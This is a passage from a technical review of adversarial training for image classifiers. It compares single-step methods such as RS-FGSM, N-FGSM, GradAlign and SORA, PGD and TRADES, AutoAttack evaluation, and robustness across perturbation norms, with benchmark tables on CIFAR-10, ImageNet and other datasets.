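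The final change to a single pixel gives the same number. After clipping, this change is exactly ε for 62.5% of starting points. For the other 37.5%, it is spread evenly between 0.25ε and ε, with a mean square of 0.4375ε². The overall mean square is therefore (0.625 + 0.375 × 0.4375)ε² ≈ 0.789ε².

At α = 2ε, the formula gives a length of √d·ε, the same as for plain FGSM. Wong and colleagues had found that RS-FGSM collapses at this step size, which fits the explanation.

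If only the length matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well as RS-FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained both on CIFAR-10 and tested them at ε = 8/255:

| Training attack | Gradient step | Accuracy under PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8/255 | 36.35 ± 1.74% |
| FGSM | 7/255 | 45.35 ± 0.48% |
| RS-FGSM | 10/255 | 45.60 ± 0.19% |

The shorter step closed almost the whole gap without randomness. But all three methods used early stopping, so the comparison does not show that a step of 7/255 would have prevented a collapse. The researchers also report that plain FGSM with a smaller step can keep its robustness at larger test budgets without early stopping, although it is still less robust than PGD training at those budgets.

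Their other results suggest that length is only part of the explanation. RS-FGSM still worked at a budget of 9/255 without early stopping. By the formula above, its perturbations at that budget have an average length equivalent to 8/255 per pixel. Plain FGSM perturbations of that length caused a complete collapse, so the random start must have done more than shorten the perturbations.

### Longer perturbations and a smoother loss

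N-FGSM is a stronger counterexample because its perturbations are longer than those of plain FGSM. Its noise is uniform between −2ε and 2ε, which has a mean square of 4ε²/3, and its gradient step adds ε². If the noise and the sign of the gradient are unrelated, the total mean square is 7ε²/3, and the typical change per coordinate is its square root, about 1.5ε. At ε = 8/255, that is about 12/255, compared with 7/255 for RS-FGSM. N-FGSM still avoided collapse at every budget up to 16/255 with PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

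De Jorge and colleagues checked whether the extra length alone could explain this success. They made the gradient step larger without adding noise, and the networks still collapsed. They also trained RS-FGSM with a budget of 12/255 and tested it at 8/255. Its robust accuracy was 0.0%, compared with 46.08% when they trained it at 8/255. So the effect of a longer perturbation depends on whether the extra length comes from noise or the gradient step.

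They suggest that strong noise acts as a hidden smoothness penalty on the loss, citing earlier theoretical work that links training on noisy inputs to a penalty on functions that change too quickly. At the end of training, the loss surfaces of their FGSM and RS-FGSM networks were distorted, while that of the N-FGSM network was about as smooth as with a method that penalises distortion directly. The gradient norm grew by several orders of magnitude when FGSM and RS-FGSM collapsed, but stayed low with N-FGSM and PGD.

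The one-pixel example suggests how the noise might help. FGSM always uses the slope at the original image, so one misleading slope there can defeat it. In the example, following the slope from a random start between −1 and 1 leads towards the dangerous side about 69% of the time. To weaken the attack reliably, the network would have to distort its loss around most possible starting points, which is presumably harder to learn than a distortion in one place.

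The evidence that noise helps by smoothing the loss surface is still indirect. Any network that has not collapsed should have a fairly smooth loss surface, whatever prevented the collapse, so plots made after training cannot show whether the smoothness prevented the collapse or resulted from avoiding it. Noise also cannot replace the attack, since de Jorge and colleagues found that training on noise alone gave no significant robustness against larger perturbations.

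MultiGrad, a method published by Golgooni and colleagues in 2021, uses noise to identify which parts of the gradient are reliable. It computes gradients from several random starts and changes only the pixels for which all the gradients have the same sign. *SORA* reports 48.60% accuracy under ten-step PGD for MultiGrad with three starts, using WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. RS-FGSM collapsed to 0.06% in the same test. But MultiGrad needs more computation and memory, and de Jorge and colleagues found that it did not prevent collapse in every setting.

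### Fixed noise and stored perturbations

Noise can help even when it doesn't show the network something new each time. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a noise pattern or pixel mask can work even if it stays the same for each image throughout training, although it can differ between images. The paper reported 45.2% robust accuracy. A mask hides some of the pixels, much like the input dropout that reduced gradient masking on MNIST, except that dropout hides different pixels each time.

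Fresh randomness is not always enough. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, random starts delayed the collapse but did not prevent it when training ran longer. The paper's method, FGSM-PGI, starts the attack from perturbations saved earlier in training, which, unlike random noise, contain information about where the network was weak.

*FastAT Benchmark* compared FGSM-PGI with RS-FGSM over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10. FGSM-PGI reached 49.89% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.08 points over three runs. RS-FGSM reached 43.09%, with a standard deviation of 5.33, so its result depended much more on the seed. But FGSM-PGI used more memory, probably because of the perturbations it stores. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images, it needed 18.6 GB, compared with 4.6 GB for RS-FGSM.

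### The budget at which RS-FGSM fails

Two studies, one by Andriushchenko and Flammarion and the other by de Jorge and colleagues, trained PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with a gradient step of 1.25ε. In both, RS-FGSM worked at ε = 8/255 and collapsed at 10/255. Other networks can fail at a smaller ε, as de Jorge and colleagues' larger network did at 8/255.

*SORA* provides a broader comparison, with four networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested with ten-step PGD:

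| Network | RS-FGSM | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 47.16 ± 0.35% | 48.73 ± 0.44% |
| ResNet-18 | 15.95 ± 21.98% | 48.76 ± 0.43% |
| SENet-18 | 31.00 ± 21.87% | 48.91 ± 0.12% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.06 ± 0.07% | 49.48 ± 0.08% |

PreAct ResNet-18 and ResNet-18 differ mainly in the order of operations within each block, yet RS-FGSM was reliable with one and unreliable with the other. The large standard deviations suggest that only some runs collapsed. For example, three runs with accuracies of 0%, 0% and 48% would have a mean of 16% and a standard deviation of about 23 points. A developer who sees RS-FGSM work at 8/255 with one network or seed therefore cannot assume that it is safe with another.

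The results on ImageNet conflict more directly. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment at a budget of 6/255, RS-FGSM collapsed after three epochs but plain FGSM did not. De Jorge and colleagues found the opposite at the same budget. Training on ImageNet takes so much computation that Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their experiment with other seeds, so chance may explain part of the disagreement.

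### GradAlign and its cost

Because the loss of gradient alignment accompanies the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried to prevent the collapse by keeping the alignment high. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\;\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

The penalty is zero if the two gradients point in the same direction, and λ sets its strength. The penalty depends only on direction, so making all the gradients smaller does not reduce it. The attack can be plain FGSM without a random start, because the penalty uses the random point η.

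With GradAlign, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 did not collapse at any budget up to 16/255, in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255, or in runs of up to 200 epochs. Clean accuracy matched that of ten-step PGD training, whereas early stopping often lowers it considerably. The results are good evidence that misaligned gradients help cause the collapse, because increasing the alignment prevented it. But GradAlign did not stop robust overfitting, and networks trained for more than 30 epochs became slightly less robust on test images.

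But the penalty made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. It contains gradients with respect to the image, so the training program has to differentiate those gradients again to update the parameters. In *FastAT Benchmark*, GradAlign took 599 minutes on Tiny ImageNet, while PGD training took 476.

N-FGSM gave almost the same robustness as GradAlign without GradAlign's penalty. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, de Jorge and colleagues measured 48.14% accuracy for GradAlign and 48.12% for N-FGSM under PGD-50-10. GradAlign was also harder to tune. With WideResNet-28-10 on SVHN, they found no competitive GradAlign setting at budgets of 6/255 and above, and some of the networks gave nearly the same output for every image.

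ELLE, a 2024 method, encourages a linear loss without differentiating twice. It picks two random points near the image and a third point on the line between them, then penalises the difference between the loss at the third point and the value interpolated linearly from the losses at the first two. In *FastAT Benchmark*, it took about half as long as GradAlign on CIFAR-10. But its average accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, so at least one run probably lost most of its robustness.

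### Overfitting to one step size

*SORA* (2026) starts from a different feature of collapsed networks, which is that a smaller attack step can fool them more often than a larger one. The paper reports that a collapsed network trained at 8/255 stayed accurate against FGSM steps of 6/255, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255, although the smaller step goes in the same direction. The network had learned to classify images correctly at about the distance used in training, but it misclassified points closer to the original image. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting.

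On this view, noise helps because it varies the size and direction of the perturbations, which makes it harder for the network to adapt to one distance. N-FGSM varies them more than RS-FGSM because its noise is stronger and it does not clip the result. This explanation is partly the same as Wong and colleagues' idea about variety, and the corner experiment does not rule it out. An attack with several steps can change direction when the loss begins to fall, so it does not depend on a random choice of distance.

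The paper also introduces a warning sign called PertAlign, the cosine similarity between the gradient used for the attack and the gradient at the resulting adversarial example. Training computes the first gradient anyway, and the second is a by-product of updating the network, so PertAlign adds almost no computation. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches (roughly an eighth of an epoch) before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. Gradient alignment fell at the same time as PertAlign but required an extra gradient. A developer could use PertAlign to decide when to stop training or switch to PGD for a few batches, without running PGD checks.

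The training method, also called SORA, uses the same two gradients to choose the size of the step. Let g be the gradient at the starting point, p the signs of its coordinates and g′ the gradient at the adversarial example. The ratio

$$r=\frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

compares the slope of the loss at the end of the step with the slope at the beginning, both measured along the direction of the attack. A ratio of 1 means that the slope has not changed, 0 means that the loss has levelled off, and a negative ratio means that the loss is already falling.

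If the loss along this direction is a quadratic curve, its slope changes at a constant rate. After a step of α, the slope has fallen to r times its original value, so it reaches zero at a distance of α/(1 − r). That is where the loss is highest. SORA replaces α in this formula with a constant, 0.02, and limits the result to 2ε:

$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(2\epsilon,\;\frac{0.02}{1-r}\Big)$$

If r is 1 or more, the method uses the upper limit. At ε = 8/255, r = 0.5 gives a maximum step of about 10/255, and r = 0 gives about 5/255. SORA averages r over previous batches instead of computing it for each image, which avoids extra gradient computations. It then starts from uniform noise between −ε and ε, draws a separate step size between 0 and α* for each coordinate, and does not clip the result to the budget.

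These results are for PreAct ResNet-18 at 8/255. PathMNIST contains small microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, and ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | N-FGSM, clean | SORA, clean | N-FGSM, AutoAttack | SORA, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.05% | 79.90% | 43.95% | 43.83% |
| PathMNIST | 74.86% | 84.88% | 1.90% | 35.54% |
| ImageNet-100 | 49.38% | 57.26% | 15.52% | 18.56% |

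On CIFAR-10, the two methods were equally robust. SORA used its maximum step size there for almost all of training, so it adapted the step size very little. Its perturbations therefore combined random starts with random step sizes, and the same calculation as for N-FGSM gives a typical change of about 1.3ε per coordinate. These perturbations were longer than those of plain FGSM, but again did not cause a collapse.

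SORA's large lead over N-FGSM on PathMNIST is partly due to tuning. The researchers used PathMNIST to choose two of SORA's settings but kept N-FGSM's recommended defaults. Other settings could reduce SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD from about 45% to 20%. Halving N-FGSM's gradient step raised its accuracy on PathMNIST from 18.84% to 37.08% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. SORA's advantage is that the same settings worked on both datasets. It was also ahead on ImageNet-100, which the researchers did not use for tuning.

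They removed parts of SORA on PathMNIST to see which ones mattered:

| Version of SORA | Accuracy under ten-step PGD |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 45.56% |
| Without random step sizes | 45.35% |
| With clamped step sizes | 34.08% |
| Without the adaptive maximum | 17.23% |

The paper emphasises varied perturbations, but on this dataset random step sizes contributed only 0.2 percentage points. Choosing a suitable maximum step size mattered far more, so these results support adapting the length of the gradient step more clearly than adding variety.

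A 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues also adapts the step size. According to the summary in *SORA*, it sets the step for each image by how closely the random noise matches the direction of the gradient. *SORA*'s experiments do not include this method, so they do not show which way of choosing the step works better.

### Whether single-step training still needs noise

*FastAT Benchmark* (2026) ran more than 20 fast training methods with the same networks, schedules and data. One of them is LIET, a 2025 method that tries to prevent collapse by removing information about the correct label during training. Both the PGD and the single-step networks in the table use weight averaging, which combines a network's parameters from different points in training.

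| Method | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | Training time, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, Tiny ImageNet | Training time, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 43.09% | 32 min | 16.33% | 135 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 32 min | 18.79% | 136 min |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 94 min | 17.87% | 599 min |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 44 min | 19.55% | 187 min |
| LIET | 49.99% | 43 min | 19.88% | 191 min |
| PGD | 50.49% | 117 min | 19.77% | 476 min |

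FGSM-PGI and LIET came within about half a percentage point of PGD in robustness on both datasets, and trained in less than half the time. They were about two points more robust than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and about one point more robust on Tiny ImageNet, but took between a third and two-fifths longer to train. The benchmark's two researchers also helped to develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be useful. For each network, the benchmark keeps the version that did best against PGD on separate validation images, which can hide a collapse later in training.

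Noise is not the only way to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Stored perturbations can replace random starts, and GradAlign can protect plain FGSM, although its penalty still needs a random point. At small budgets, plain FGSM often works without either. But noise is still attractive because it needs no extra gradients and almost no extra memory, and N-FGSM had one of the best combinations of speed and robustness on Tiny ImageNet. SORA also keeps the random start, so its results do not show that an adaptive step size could replace noise. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM with strong noise and the default gradient step had 18.84% accuracy under ten-step PGD but only 1.90% under AutoAttack. A developer who moves to a new kind of image should therefore check the network with more than a short PGD attack.

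## Multi-step training with random starts, and attacks of other kinds

N-FGSM usually comes within a few percentage points of PGD training with much less computation, but PGD training remains the standard of comparison. PGD training also uses noise. Mądry and colleagues start each attack at a random point within the budget and then take several gradient steps. With several steps, the random start matters less for training than in single-step methods, but it is useful for testing a finished network.

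### The random start when many steps follow

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 brightness levels each and ε = 8. The steps can move a pixel by up to 14 levels, and the allowed range is 16 levels wide, so a pixel can reach the end that the gradient points towards from seven-eighths of the possible starting values. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, which can move a pixel by up to 0.4 in a range 0.6 wide. A pixel can then reach a given end from only two-thirds of the starting values, so the start has more influence on the result.

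The start can also decide which local maximum the attack reaches. In the earlier one-pixel example, the loss has four local maxima between −1 and 1. An attack that takes very small steps ends at the one uphill from its starting point:

| Starting point | End point | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.69 | −1 | 1.15 |
| −0.69 to −0.10 | −0.56 | 0.77 |
| −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 to 1 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

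An attack that starts at the original image, δ = 0, always stops at 0.11, however many steps it takes. A random start reaches the worst point about 16% of the time. Training visits each image once per epoch and draws a new start each time. If the network stayed the same for 20 epochs, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the 20 attacks reached the worst point. For this reason, Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times on the same batch.

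Their restart experiment suggests that attacks are more reliable on real networks than in this example. The 100,000 attacks on each image reached maxima with similar losses, but these maxima were about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, and the directions to them were nearly perpendicular. On a straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single gradient step from that image would not have found them.

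If most starting points lead to a similar loss, a random start should add little to PGD training beyond what the extra steps provide. Mądry and colleagues did not report a network trained from the clean image with the same number of steps, so their results do not measure how much the random start contributes. Wong and colleagues found that a random start greatly improves single-step training, but this benefit may not carry over to PGD, because a single-step attack has no later steps to correct a misleading first gradient.

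The extra steps matter, since FGSM training with a large ε gave no robustness against PGD. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to the narrow set of examples FGSM produces. But PGD training needed a large enough network. Small networks trained on PGD examples assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the task when trained on clean images.

### Noise in TRADES

TRADES, a method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), also adds noise before a multi-step attack, but for a different reason. Its objective has one term for accuracy on clean images and another for stability:

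$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

The second term compares the network's output on the altered image x′ with its output on the clean image x, without using the correct label. A larger 1/λ gives this term more weight. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising 1/λ from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 44.68% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72%.

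The attack has to maximise the second term, but at x′ = x the term is at its minimum because the two outputs are identical. The gradient there is zero, so an attack that started at the clean image would never move. TRADES therefore starts the attack from the clean image plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a thirtieth of the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.031.

Such a small amount of noise is enough because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. In the earlier three-pixel example, the classifier gives "cat" a score of 0.4, which is a probability of 0.599. If the noise lowers the score by 0.002, the probability falls by about 0.0005. The gradient is then tiny but no longer zero, so the attack takes a full-sized step. The noise also determines the direction of the step in this example. If it had raised the score, the attack would have made the classifier more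 confident in the correct answer, because that also increases the difference between the outputs.

### Restarts as a test

When testing a network, an attacker can try several starts and needs only one to succeed. In the one-pixel example, a single random start finds the worst point 16% of the time, but with ten starts, at least one finds it 82% of the time. Restarts can therefore show that a network seemed robust only because the attack began at an unhelpful point.

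Mądry and colleagues varied both the steps and the restarts in tests of their MNIST network:

| Steps | One start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Going from one start to 20 lowered accuracy about twice as much as going from 40 steps to 100, but took far more computation. The drop is consistent with the finding that the final losses cluster, because a small difference in loss can change the network's answer for an image near the boundary between two classes. The test counts an image as misclassified if any of the 20 attacks fools the network.

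An outside evaluation described in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) found a larger effect on CIFAR-10. Increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered the network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Adding 1,000 random restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The last figure comes from 1,000 test images and has a sampling error of about ±3 points, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

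*Self-Progressing Robust Training* (2020) tested three CIFAR-10 training methods against attacks with one to ten random starts. It reported that extra starts lowered accuracy only slightly and did not change the methods' ranking. But repeating an attack does not help if every run has the same weakness. For example, a vanishing gradient can stop an attack wherever it starts.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its loss function. They found that PGD's loss often stops rising after a few steps, well below what a better search can reach, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

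Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and shortens them as it goes. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70 and several later points. It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last check. After halving, it continues from the best point found. The large early steps do some of the exploring that random restarts would otherwise do.

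The problem with the usual loss, cross-entropy, is that it depends on the scale of the network's class scores. Suppose that the scores are 5 for the correct class and 3 and 1 for the others. The cross-entropy loss is 0.14, and the attack has a gradient to follow. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but the loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, along with the gradient. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) instead:

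$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. In the example, the DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. The DLR is positive when the network gives the wrong answer.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, with the same settings for every network:

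- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, run once for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that aims for a particular wrong class, run for nine different classes.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, also run for nine classes.
- Square, which uses random search and up to 5,000 queries instead of gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. The variety matters because one attack can fail on almost every image where another succeeds. One CIFAR-10 network kept 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 0.00% against Auto-PGD with the DLR loss.

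Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks without random components. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one, with a drop of more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. These are some of the results for adversarially trained networks:

| Training | Data | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
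| RS-FGSM | CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| PGD with early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 58% | 53.42% |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 56.43% | 53.08% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 58.6% | 29.35% |
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | MNIST | 89.62% | 88.50% |
| RS-FGSM | MNIST | 88.77% | 82.93% |

The three-point drop for the original PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network is modest, so Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that other gradient attacks would do little better than PGD held up fairly well for their own network. Bilateral adversarial training, a method designed to be fast, lost half its reported accuracy. Adversarial training therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will be as robust as reported when tested with a better attack.

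On MNIST, the networks trained with RS-FGSM and PGD differed by about a point under the PGD attack, but the RS-FGSM network was 5.6 points worse under AutoAttack. Square alone reduced its accuracy to 83.07%, whereas Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced it only to 86.68%. Because Square does not use gradients, this suggests that RS-FGSM training had left some gradient masking at ε = 0.3, the budget at which exact verification had been too slow. On CIFAR-10, the RS-FGSM network lost no more accuracy than the PGD-trained one.

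*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) used AutoAttack to compare N-FGSM with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100 at four budgets. At the smallest budget, N-FGSM reached 22.68% accuracy and PGD training 23.78%. N-FGSM was also behind by about a point or less at the next two. At the largest, PGD training kept 4.13%, while N-FGSM fell to 0.00% on all three seeds. Strong noise therefore delays the collapse to larger budgets but does not rule it out.

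### RobustBench and the best current results

RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranks published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack or a stronger known attack. It excludes defences with random components, with gradients that are generally zero, or with an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because these features often obstruct attacks without making the network much more robust.

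Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 networks in four of its rankings with networks trained without a defence. The last column covers only the 90 networks for which he had a clean accuracy for exactly the same architecture:

| Data and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.92 points |
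| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points |

PGD training has typically reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the start. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 95.2% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training, a loss of 7.9 points.

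Sources differ on which CIFAR-10 network is the most robust. Bunzel names one with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. It uses MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. An October 2024 copy of the project's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* lists the same network second, with 73.10%, behind one by Bartoldson and colleagues with 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists the Bartoldson network first.

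The rankings probably differ because they use different columns. A copy of the ranking in Nicholas Carlini's *Initial Query* has one column for accuracy under AutoAttack and another for the lowest accuracy under any known attack. If a stronger attack has since lowered the MeanSparse figure from 75.28% to 73.10%, both rankings are correct. The choice of attack would then change the figure by 2.18 points, more than the 0.61 points that separate first and second place.

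The Bartoldson network is 29.7 points more robust than the one that Mądry and colleagues trained, and the MeanSparse network, at its higher figure, is 31.2 points more robust. Better inner maximisation is not the only reason, since both networks are also much larger. Two earlier leaders, with 71.07% and 70.69%, trained on an extra 50 million synthetic images.

### Changes outside the training budget

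AutoAttack tests one norm at a time, so a network can lead the ℓ∞ ranking and still fail when the attacker rotates the image or replaces a few pixels. Ensemble adversarial training does not address this, because its source models all produce ℓ∞ perturbations. Adding noise before the attack does not address it either. At ε = 8/255, an N-FGSM training image differs from the original by at most 24 brightness levels in any coordinate, so training never includes a pixel that changes from black to white.

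Tramèr and colleagues tested an MNIST network that resisted ℓ∞ perturbations. When they rotated the images by 20° and then ran an iterative attack, accuracy fell to 65%. When they also flipped five pixels, it fell below 50%. Tramèr and Boneh later reduced a similar network's accuracy to 0.2%, but their attacker could search for the most harmful rotation and shift for each image.

Schott and colleagues reported in 2018 that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues remained highly vulnerable to ℓ2 perturbations. The network was even less robust than an undefended one when the attacker could change a small number of pixels by any amount.

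This last threat model limits the ℓ0 norm, the number of changed pixels. *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models* adapts PGD to it by splitting the perturbation into the new pixel values and a mask that selects which pixels to change. A binary mask has no useful gradient, so the attack updates a continuous version and converts it back. One version of the attack updates the pixel values using only the gradients of the selected pixels. This can be slow to converge, so the attack also uses a version with the gradients of all pixels. It also reinitialises at random during the search, much like a restart in PGD.

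*SparsePGD Poster* gives results for CIFAR-10 when the attacker may change 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels. Two networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255 had clean accuracies of 87.4% and 84.6%. Under a combination of sparse attacks, their accuracy fell to 5.3% and 6.7%, compared with 0.0% for an undefended network. The ℓ∞ training therefore helped slightly, unlike in the MNIST test. Accuracy also depended on the attack used, and the weakest sparse attack left the first network with 52.6%.

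Adversarially trained networks can also do worse than ordinary ones on image changes that involve no attacker. The documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* includes a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, compared with 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% for three ℓ∞-trained networks. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which improves average accuracy over the full set of artificial corruptions.

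*Auto-ART* reports a broader comparison, in which the "multi-norm worst-case gap" averaged 23.5 percentage points over ten CIFAR-10 networks. This gap is presumably the drop from a network's ℓ∞ accuracy to its accuracy under the most damaging norm. The figure warrants some caution because the paper lists one network's robust accuracy as 64.58%, while RobustBench's documentation gives 60.73% for that network and 64.58% for a much larger one.

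### Training on several kinds of perturbation

The obvious remedy is to train on every kind of change that the developer expects. Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing this with n attacks A₁, …, Aₙ. One trains only on the most harmful result for each image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i} L(\theta,A_i(x),y)\Big]$$

The other trains on all the results and averages their losses:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,A_i(x),y)\Big]$$

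If an ℓ∞ attack raises an image's loss to 2 and a rotation raises it to 0.5, the first method trains only on the ℓ∞ attack for that update. The second trains on both, even if the network already handles one of them well.

Both methods can make a network robust to more than one type of perturbation, but neither matched networks trained on each type separately. On MNIST, training on gradient-based ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together gave only about 50% accuracy, because gradient masking made some of the training attacks ineffective. Training on more types of perturbation therefore still requires a good attack of each type. The amount of computation also grows with the number of attacks. With three seven-step attacks, each batch needs 21 gradient computations for the attacks plus those for the update, compared with eight in total for ordinary seven-step training.

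Developers can also train on sparse attacks, and *SparsePGD Poster* describes versions of PGD training and TRADES that do this. To make the attack suitable for training, the researchers vary the number of pixels it may change and choose at random between its two ways of computing gradients. Like the noise in single-step training, this exposes the network to more varied perturbations, but within a different threat model.

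Training against a single type of attack takes less computation than running several attacks on each image, and the robustness can carry over well to other types, as it did with ℓ2 training in the ImageNet experiments of Kang and colleagues. The developer still has to test the network on the other types, because training against some perturbations, such as elastic deformations, carries over badly.
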